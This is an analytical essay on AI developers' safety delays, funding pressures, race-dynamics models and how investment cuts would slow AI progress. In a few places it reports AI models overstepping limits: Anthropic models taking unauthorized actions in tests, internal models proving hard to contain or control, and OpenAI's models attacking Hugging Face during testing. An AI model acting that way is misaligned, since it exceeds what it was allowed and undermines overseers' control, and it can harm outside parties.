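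Revenue was some 20% below the company's expectations, which implies that it had expected about $62.5 billion and fell short by $12.5 billion. If GPT-6.1 Astra had raised sales by 10%, it would have added roughly $5 billion, or two-fifths of the shortfall. A 3% increase would have covered about an eighth of it.

The smaller effect seems more likely. OpenAI had released three other GPT-6 models in September, so customers already had something new to buy. It also said it would use GPT-6.1 Astra's base model for later versions of GPT-6, so if that base was why GPT-6.2 disappointed users, GPT-6.1 might have disappointed them too. The cancellation could still have contributed to GPT-6.2's poor reception if OpenAI hurried the replacement or made it more restrictive to fix the earlier faults, but there is no public evidence that it did either.

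At the earlier estimate of $41 million for each week's delay, two months without the model would have cost OpenAI about $360 million directly, which it could afford with more than $100 billion in cash. The damage to its fundraising could be greater, because investors were deciding whether to value the company at $1.25 trillion while its revenue was not growing.

### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later listed this among nine safety decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. He wrote that it had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. He also said that rivals sometimes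 used Anthropic's strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it.

Leads of this kind do not last. By October, Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Still, Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, although its best models were not generally available for most of that period. Revenue might have grown faster with them on sale, but holding them back clearly did not cripple the business.

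That summer Anthropic also paused some training after its models took unauthorized actions, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models had been running without their normal cyber safeguards for a test, and that in one case an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured.

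On November 30, Amodei said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The pause holds back models that Anthropic could otherwise sell now. He said the company had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

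The six-week delay, by contrast, affected a model that Anthropic had not begun to train. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first stage, from November to January so that it had time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer if progress was too slow.

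If the delay pushed back a release by the full six weeks, Anthropic might lose up to $2.5 billion in sales, based on the earlier upper estimate of $420 million a week. That is about 1% of the cash, short-term investments and credit available to the company after its share sale. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81 billion. The $93.5 billion reported elsewhere probably includes proceeds from extra shares that banks may buy after an offering.

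### Why the share price is weak evidence

Anthropic's shares opened about 7% higher on the day of the announcement and closed up 15.9%, at $106.45. The shares had started rising before Amodei published his essay, which suggests that investors were not rewarding caution.

Anthropic's shares had fallen to the $70s the previous week, well below the offering price of $83. On November 30 they reached $107, up 36% in five days, according to *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking* (Tangermann, 2026), which implies a starting price of about $79. The last closing price before the essay was $91.88, so the shares had already gained about 17%, slightly more than they gained on November 30.

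On Monday evening, Anthropic published research in which its unreleased models had found a theoretical attack that slightly weakened two standards designed to resist future quantum computers, with no risk to today's data, according to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*. The result was much less dramatic than weekend rumors that Anthropic had used AI to break RSA-2048, a form of encryption that protects much of the internet. Reuters had fueled the excitement earlier on Monday by reporting that the company was preparing an announcement about encryption.

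Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Just Released the Results That Had the Cybersecurity World Sweating Bullets*, attributes the rally to the rumors. But the shares held their gains on Tuesday morning, after investors knew the truth, so something else may have helped, such as a recovery from the earlier fall in AI shares. Investors may also have liked the delay for reasons unrelated to caution, since a company that needs stronger security for its next model implies that the model will be valuable.

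In September, Jackson saw signs that talk of safety problems at OpenAI was unsettling investors. On November 30, Anthropic's shareholders seem to have been less worried about a six-week delay than encouraged by the good news they expected.

### How much time the delay buys

A month before the announcement, Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. It would accept outside evaluators, but it wanted any broader slowdown to apply to the whole industry. It also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI.

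The November delay contradicts a strict version of that reading, because Anthropic acted alone. Anthropic was willing to give up some of its lead, but it had not promised to fall behind. Amodei also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though they think their model slightly underestimates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods with the models they already have and use what they learn when training begins.

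Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is a large part of a company's lead over its rivals, but the delay may hardly affect when the industry reaches a given capability.

Anthropic's other experiment, which could matter more, is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic continued this practice as AI took over more of that research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate a 37-day delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

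The total can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to every new model. Six generations of models would add up to 84 days of waiting, but researchers would lose less time because they could keep using the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. All these estimates assume that AI will soon greatly speed up its own development. They are more useful for comparing the two measures than for predicting dates.

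### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic gave up revenue more openly in February 2026, when it refused a US Defense Department request to allow any lawful use of Claude. The company, which had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its sales to military contractors. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked much of the government's action.

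The contract was worth only about four days of Anthropic's sales at the time. Losing contractors and other nervous customers would have been much worse, and the company told the court that the dispute might cost it billions of dollars. Instead, its revenue more than doubled in the next quarter, and publicity from the dispute helped send Claude to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. Anthropic could not have counted on either result when it refused.

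OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours and said it contained similar limits. Turning down a customer therefore might not prevent the use a developer objects to, though it can make the terms a public issue.

The dispute was about what a customer could do with a model, not how long a developer tests it. In the same week, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its safeguards fell behind. Because a company can be firm about one kind of safety and more flexible about another, the refusal is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a risky but profitable launch.

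### What makes caution affordable or profitable

Delays are easier for a developer with plenty of cash. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised before going public. OpenAI's case is more informative because it cancelled a flagship model while losing a lot of money. But OpenAI also had enough cash to last for years, so neither case shows what a developer would do if a delay threatened its survival.

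Incidents gave both companies another reason to be careful, because a model that attacks outsiders can bring lawsuits and new regulation and frighten the businesses that provide most of the industry's revenue. Several of the pauses followed such incidents. Anthropic's six-week delay is more unusual because, by Amodei's account, nothing had gone wrong.

Staff also have some power, because frontier developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers. In July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies, asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories noted that each company faced "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and they did not expect their employers to solve this problem by themselves.

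Amodei says hiring can spread good practices. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. Mowshowitz agrees this can help but suspects that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices mainly to show that they would fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts people. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that Anthropic sometimes makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not.

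### The critics' case

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometers an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks it should stop, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. The evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company could pause for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

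Anthropic and OpenAI can also reverse their decisions. Anthropic calls the 14-day wait an experiment, and it will judge for itself when its misuse filters are good enough to resume releases. OpenAI decides when its models are safe enough to train with tools again. Jackson thinks OpenAI was right to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra but calls it "negligent and naive" to leave such choices to any private company, especially when rivals could use the delay to overtake it.

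Others doubt the companies' motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who did not think an earlier Anthropic proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and was presenting a natural gap as a sacrifice. Outsiders cannot check this without the company's training schedule. Another reader replied that such a public deception would probably provoke a whistleblower.

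Days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The criticism may have encouraged Anthropic to announce its precautions when it did, though Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

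Keeping a model off the market also leaves some of the danger in place. In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That would protect the public from misuse by customers, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any customer could use them.

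## Whether rivalry or lack of money explains the record

A developer may cut safety work because it needs money or because it fears that a rival will get ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic face both pressures, so their records alone are not enough to separate the two. The difference matters because new funding relieves a shortage of money but may also let a company race faster. If money is the main cause, we would expect companies that fund AI with profits from other businesses to have better safety records, and developers to have loosened their commitments when funds were low.

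### How a race erodes safety without a shortage of money

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

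A team gets 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. All choose the same s, so each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it might have won anyway, and in that case it has added to its own risk of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost:

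s = µ ÷ (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, they take full precautions. The table applies the model's formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know nothing | If each knows its own capability | If all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is usually more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them, or a lower µ, which means that cutting corners counts for more than skill. Disaster also becomes more likely when every team can see the others' capabilities, because the leader then takes precautions only in proportion to its lead and takes more risk when another team is close behind.

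None of these payoffs depends on a team's budget, debt or sales, so teams with unlimited money would make the same choices. Boeing similarly hurried the 737 MAX in a profitable year because Airbus had a rival aircraft. Money could still matter by changing e. A start-up that would fail if a rival won has a high e, while Alphabet's would be lower because it would still have its advertising business. But the model gives every team the same e, so it does not predict how a rich team would behave against a desperate one.

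The teams in this model choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. The risk of a disaster, which would end both firms' profits, depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. When that risk is low, both firms race. When it is high enough, restraint is an equilibrium and racing is not, because each firm can slow down knowing that its rival also wants to avoid disaster. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress and build a lead before anyone responds.

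Some developers have described their position in similar terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said, "I think so." Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a deal.

### How impatient a developer would have to be

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure how much of developers' haste comes from rivalry. In the main scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates its own engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months. The scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and rivalry accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk between racing and the common limit.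 If the assumed chance is 25%, rivalry accounts for 44% of the difference.

The calculation also gives a way to compare rivalry with a need for quick money. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, a measure of total risk, by 0.083. Gan assumes that developers discount future gains by only 0.25% a month. Each of the three counts just a third of the hazard it creates, which triples the effect of impatience to 0.75%, still far below 8.3%. Gan attributes the rest to the prize for arriving first. Without that prize, developers would race as fast only if their discount rate were:

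8.3% ÷ 3 ≈ 2.8% a month, or about 39% a year

That rate is high but not absurd for a young company that must show investors quick growth. The large role of rivalry in Gan's results therefore depends partly on assuming that developers are patient, because a developer desperate for revenue might hurry almost as much even with no prize to win.

An experiment in which people played a simplified race for money also provides some evidence. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but risked a setback later. Raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no significant difference to their choices. Participants were much more likely to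 choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe choices, but that result was less robust. The researchers had not planned either of these last two analyses in advance.

### Google, Meta and xAI

In spring 2025, three companies with very different finances released models within about three weeks of each other with little or no safety documentation. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which describes how a developer built and tested a model. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as thin as the one Google eventually produced. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, arguing that it was "not a frontier model". Alphabet and Meta were earning tens of billions of dollars a year while OpenAI was losing money, so lack of money is unlikely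 to be the common cause. But late documentation is weaker evidence than shortened testing, because a company can test carefully and publish slowly.

Google's lapse was more serious because it had promised the US government and an international summit that it would report on its models' risks. It published a six-page card three weeks after the launch. It also told TIME that it had shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing it. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust". According to Fortune, Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It later said that its models undergo rigorous checks, including by the UK institute. This is consistent with what it told TIME, but checks done after a release cannot prevent the release of a dangerous model.

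Google has since done better. The Stack noted that it had a detailed safety report for Gemini 3 Pro ready on launch day in November 2025. In September 2026 it first released Gemini 4 Argon only to a small group of cybersecurity defenders, two weeks before general release. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages and covers outside testing and the risk of losing control of the model. Neither money nor simple fear of falling behind explains the improvement, because Alphabet had plenty of money throughout and Google was trying to catch up at the time. But the slower pace was partly involuntary. Mills (2026) reports in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google missed a planned June release, partly because of poor morale.

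Meta's worst lapse involved its consumer chatbots, which it wanted people to use but whose revenue it did not need to survive. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that the company's internal rules let the chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that legal, policy and engineering staff had approved those rules. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine but said it had removed the passages, which it called mistakes. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version. Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring.

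Elon Musk's xAI was the least financially secure of the three, reportedly spending about $1 billion a month in mid-2025. It released Grok 4 that July without a safety report and published one about six weeks later. The day before the launch, Grok had praised Hitler on X. The company apologized and blamed a change to the surrounding software, not the model. In January 2026, users used Grok to make sexualized images of real women and children. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors. X first limited image generation to paying users, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

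Of the three, xAI arguably has the worst record, which fits the idea that poorer companies take less care. But Musk also wanted looser moderation at Twitter, so his views may explain xAI's record as much as its finances do. Google and Meta had serious lapses despite large profits.

### When commitments changed

OpenAI and Anthropic each published their most criticized policy change shortly after announcing a very large funding round.

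| Company | Date | Funding position | Change in safety practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | March 2025 | Alphabet earned about $100 billion in 2024 | Looser: released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card |
| OpenAI | April 15, 2025 | 15 days after announcing a $40 billion round | Looser: allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model |
| xAI | July 9, 2025 | About a week after raising $10 billion in shares and debt | Looser: released Grok 4 without a safety report |
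| Meta | August 2025 | Earned about $62 billion in 2024 | Stricter: removed chatbot rules on romance with children after Reuters asked about them |
| Google | November 2025 | Still highly profitable | Stricter: safety report ready when Gemini 3 Pro launched |
| xAI | January 2026 | Announced a $20 billion round that month | Stricter: limited Grok's image editing after a scandal |
| Meta | January 2026 | Still highly profitable | Stricter: suspended teenagers' access to AI characters |
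| Anthropic | February 24, 2026 | 12 days after announcing a $30 billion round | Looser: dropped its commitment to pause alone |
| OpenAI | September 28, 2026 | Large losses, but more than $100 billion in cash | Stricter: confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic | November 30, 2026 | 11 days after its shares began trading | Stricter: delayed training its next model |

OpenAI and Anthropic published their looser rules after raising the money, which is evidence against the simplest version of the money explanation, that an immediate shortage of cash forced the changes. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a company decides on a policy before publishing it. The testers who complained about OpenAI in April 2025 were describing things that had already happened, probably while it was still negotiating with investors. OpenAI's funding was also conditional, since SoftBank,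 the main investor, could have cut the round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

A developer may also wait until investors have committed before announcing something that could damage its reputation. Or the timing may be a coincidence. If a company completes a large round every six months, the two weeks after each one cover about 8% of the year. Two changes that were independent of the funding and of each other would both fall in such a window only 0.6% of the time. But the changes may not be independent of the funding, because a new model can both attract investors and prompt a company to rewrite its rules. OpenAI released its o3 model the day after it published the revised framework.

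### Why five companies cannot settle it

Even a clear pattern among these companies would prove little. Suppose Google and Meta had been the two most careful of the five. There are ten possible pairs, so that result would occur by luck one time in ten.

The evidence also depends on what each company disclosed or failed to keep secret, so a company that makes few promises and has few leaks can look safer than it is. Outsiders could tell that Google's model card was late because Google had promised one. They learned about Meta's chatbot rules only because someone gave Reuters the document.

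Politics and competition changed at the same time as company finances. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap model that alarmed its American rivals. Either could have contributed to that spring's thin documentation. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause the same week as its dispute with the Pentagon. In September 2026, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents, all five developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limits on speed. Companies with very different finances made the same promises on the same day, so the accord does not help to separate the effects of rivalry from those of lack of money.

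### Pressure from expected revenue

A developer with plenty of cash can still be under financial pressure, because its share price depends on revenue it has yet to earn. OpenAI's target valuation of $1.25 trillion is 25 times its annualized revenue. If investors would pay only five times revenue for a company they expected to stop growing, OpenAI would be worth $250 billion without expected growth, and the other $1 trillion would depend on that growth. News that reduced the value investors placed on the growth by 5% would cost shareholders $50 billion, far more than OpenAI would lose in sales by briefly delaying a model.

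Cash reserves do not remove this pressure. OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, so a lower valuation would make them harder to keep. OpenAI would also have to sell a larger stake in the company to raise the same amount. A stock market listing makes any fall in value public at once. Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on AI over the next five years, and Mills argues that developers will have to outpace their competitors to earn a profit on that spending.

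In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) applied this criticism to Anthropic before its listing. He thought Amodei was genuinely concerned about safety but put his commercial ambitions first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". But Anthropic did delay its next model soon after going public. Amodei also warned, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that "a race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could make AI's risks worse.

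The revenue shortfall and the race may therefore be partly the same cause. A developer that cannot cover its costs from sales needs investors, and investors pay most for a company they expect to lead. Their money buys the computing power that helps the company stay ahead. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that a company unable to raise capital for computing risks becoming obsolete, and cites OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit structure as an example of this pressure. In the 2013 race model, dependence on investors raises e, because a developer that comes second may lose both the prize and the funding it needs to continue.

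Alphabet depends much less than OpenAI on outside investors to fund its AI, but it could still hurry to protect its existing revenue, since people who ask a chatbot may stop using its search engine. OpenAI is hurrying to earn revenue it has promised. Rivalry and lack of money would be easier to tell apart as causes if a leading developer lost its funding while still well ahead of its rivals, but that had not happened by December 2026.

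## How an investment pullback would slow AI progress

If disappointed investors pull back, capital becomes more expensive and companies build fewer data centers. AI developers then get less computing power, so their researchers run fewer experiments and smaller training runs, which slows progress. Each of these effects takes time, and companies can soften all of them. A loss of investor confidence might take two years or more to noticeably slow improvement in the most advanced models.

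### From investors to data centers

Share prices and interest rates can change within days, but they affect a company's funding only when it next needs to raise money. If a developer raises $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its existing shareholders give up about 1.6% of the company. At half that valuation they would give up 3.2%, which is unwelcome but not much of a reason to stop building. OpenAI and Anthropic could also delay raising money, since each holds more than $100 billion.

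Companies that build data centers with borrowed money have less time. Suppose a company borrows $8 billion for a data center and expects to earn $200 million a year after paying 7% interest. At 10%, it would pay another $240 million a year in interest and lose $40 million, so it would probably cancel the project. CoreWeave, which rents AI computing to other companies, is exposed to this risk. Hof reported in October 2026 that worries about CoreWeave's debt had lowered the share prices of similar companies. The heads of Intel and Broadcom had also said that capital was starting to limit AI's expansion.

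Even then, much of the construction would continue, because companies order chips, power and buildings years ahead. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Meta's leases on two large data centers in Texas and Louisiana don't start until 2028 and 2029. A drop in new orders in 2027 might therefore have little effect on capacity opening before 2028.

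Large technology companies can also pay for data centers out of profits, but they have less to spare than before. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had $62 billion in free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. Alphabet's shortfall was partly due to a European fine and the cost of chips it planned to sell.

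Meta's revenue rose 26% in that quarter, but its costs rose 68% and its operating profit fell 37% to $13 billion (Meta, 2026). Legal settlements also reduced the profit, according to *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). If these companies keep increasing their capital spending faster than their income, they will have to borrow more, and lenders will have more influence over how much they build. Meta had already sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025 and secured another $30 billion of off-balance-sheet debt through a joint venture, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*.

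### From data centers to experiments

A company that stops buying chips still has the ones it already owns. Alphabet expects its servers and networking equipment to last about six years. AI chips may lose most of their economic value sooner, because heavy use wears them out and newer chips do the same work more cheaply, but older chips can still run experiments.

A cut in purchases slows the growth of a developer's computing stock before it reduces the total. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a developer with 100 units of computing would plan to have 220 a year later. If it buys only half as much as planned, it will have 160. If it buys another 60 units the following year, it will reach 220 one year late, ignoring any chips that wear out.

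Some slowdown is likely even if investors stay enthusiastic. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. On the 2025 trend, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay that to about 2035.

If OpenAI gave up a data center, for example, Google or Anthropic might rent it, perhaps at a lower price. The most advanced models would then improve almost as fast as before, though a different company might build them. A pullback would slow the whole field only if it reduced the computing available to the best-funded developers as well as the weakest.

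When a developer has less computing, its managers can decide within weeks what to cut. Dean and Larsen give an example in which 64% of a developer's computing goes to making models more capable and 19% to serving customers. If that developer lost a fifth of its computing and took the whole cut from capabilities research, that research would fall from 64% to 44% of the original total, a cut of 31%. A company short of revenue would have good reason to do this, since serving customers brings in money sooner than experiments do. A company with plenty of cash might instead limit free use so that its researchers keep their computing.

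### How much slower progress would be

Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same capability with less computing. Researchers combine it with the growth of computing itself in a measure called effective computing:

growth in effective computing = growth in computing × algorithmic progress

If computing grows 4-fold a year and algorithmic progress is 6-fold, effective computing grows 24-fold. With computing flat, it would still grow 6-fold. That does not mean progress falls to a quarter of its old pace, because capability seems to rise by about the same amount each time effective computing doubles. The number of doublings per year is therefore what matters, and a ratio of logarithms compares them:

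new pace ÷ old pace = ln 6 ÷ ln 24 ≈ 56%

If having fewer experiments also cut algorithmic progress to 3-fold, the pace would be ln 3 ÷ ln 24, or about 35%.

The 6-fold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined results for 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, allowing comparisons between models that had never been run on the same test. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimated algorithmic progress at about 3.5-fold a year, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.9-fold to 37-fold. It also cites an estimate that the computing used to train frontier models grew 4- to 5-fold a year.

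| Growth in computing | Algorithmic progress | Pace if computing stops growing | Pace if algorithmic progress also halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 6-fold | 56% | 35% |
| 4.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 45% | 20% |
| 2.2-fold | 6-fold | 69% | 43% |
| 2.2-fold | 3.5-fold | 61% | 27% |

The 2.2-fold figure covers OpenAI's whole stock of computing, while the 4.5-fold figure covers individual training runs, so the rows do not measure quite the same thing.

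Newer evidence favors the rows with slower growth in computing and faster algorithmic progress. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan added that outsiders had typically overestimated the computing used. If so, better methods must have contributed more to past gains than outsiders thought.

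The figure includes both reinforcement learning and the first stage of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A reader replied that "most" doesn't rule out the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more.

With 2.2-fold growth in computing and 6-fold algorithmic progress, a stall in computing growth would slow AI progress to 43% to 69% of its former pace. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models improved each year by about the difference in capability between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At the slower pace, that gain would take 17 to 28 months. However, their trend runs only to 2025, and progress has sped up since.

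### Whether better methods depend on computing

The widest disagreement is about how much a pullback would slow algorithmic progress. Researchers find better methods partly by testing them on chips, so a shortage of computing power slows the search. But thinking harder about which experiments to run takes very little computing power.

Whitfill and colleagues assume that experiments are the bottleneck. They also assume that ideas may get harder to find, so researchers need more and more experiments to keep up the same rate of improvement. Over the long run, this gives:

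growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = constant × growth rate of computing for experiments

If computing stops growing, algorithmic progress fades too. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of AI's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. When the model also includes the growth in OpenAI's research staff, the reduction is about 45%. By the same formula, a complete halt in the growth of computing would reduce progress by about 90%, far more than any row in the table.

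A test of part of the theory compared small and large models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of computing. Time horizon rose fairly steadily with the amount of computing used in training, though the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the claim that smaller training runs produce weaker models. It provides much less evidence about whether fewer experiments produce worse methods, which the theory assumes.

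Kaplan's account suggests the opposite, since Anthropic improved its models quickly without enormous training runs. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite a better first stage of training. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of the difference.

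But a developer with small training runs may still need a lot of computing. In one check, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of research computing, so experiments take most of the rest. Kaplan calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic may have been able to train good models cheaply because it had already spent so much on experiments.

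Small experiments may also miss some improvements. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or only 1.9-fold a year. Their tests left out reinforcement learning and used at most 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶.

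Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a large one 4 times as efficient. If a developer's computing power stopped growing, it would gain less from such methods than its past algorithmic progress suggests. Davidson expects this effect to be small because AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months.

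The dispute can't be settled from history, because computing and methods have improved together for years and nobody has seen how the frontier moves when computing stays flat. The table's figures are more plausible for the first year or so of a stall, when researchers could still use ideas from earlier experiments. Whitfill and colleagues' model would become more relevant the longer the stall lasted.

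They also used the model to forecast the effect of a milder slowdown, based on OpenAI's 2025 plan for computing spending. AI that completes month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. OpenAI has since changed its plans, so these dates are outdated, but they show how a modest difference in growth rates can delay progress by years.

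### If AI does the research

AI systems already do a growing share of AI research, which could make progress either more or less sensitive to computing. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a standard economic formula for combining two inputs, here research labor (L) and computing (K). With equal weights, it is:

pace of progress = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

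The value of ρ (rho) determines how well labor (L) and computing (K) can replace each other. If ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would speed up progress only about 30-fold, because they would be waiting for experiments. In this case automation makes computing more important. Halving computing slows progress by 30% when L and K both start at 1, but by 50% when AI labor is unlimited.

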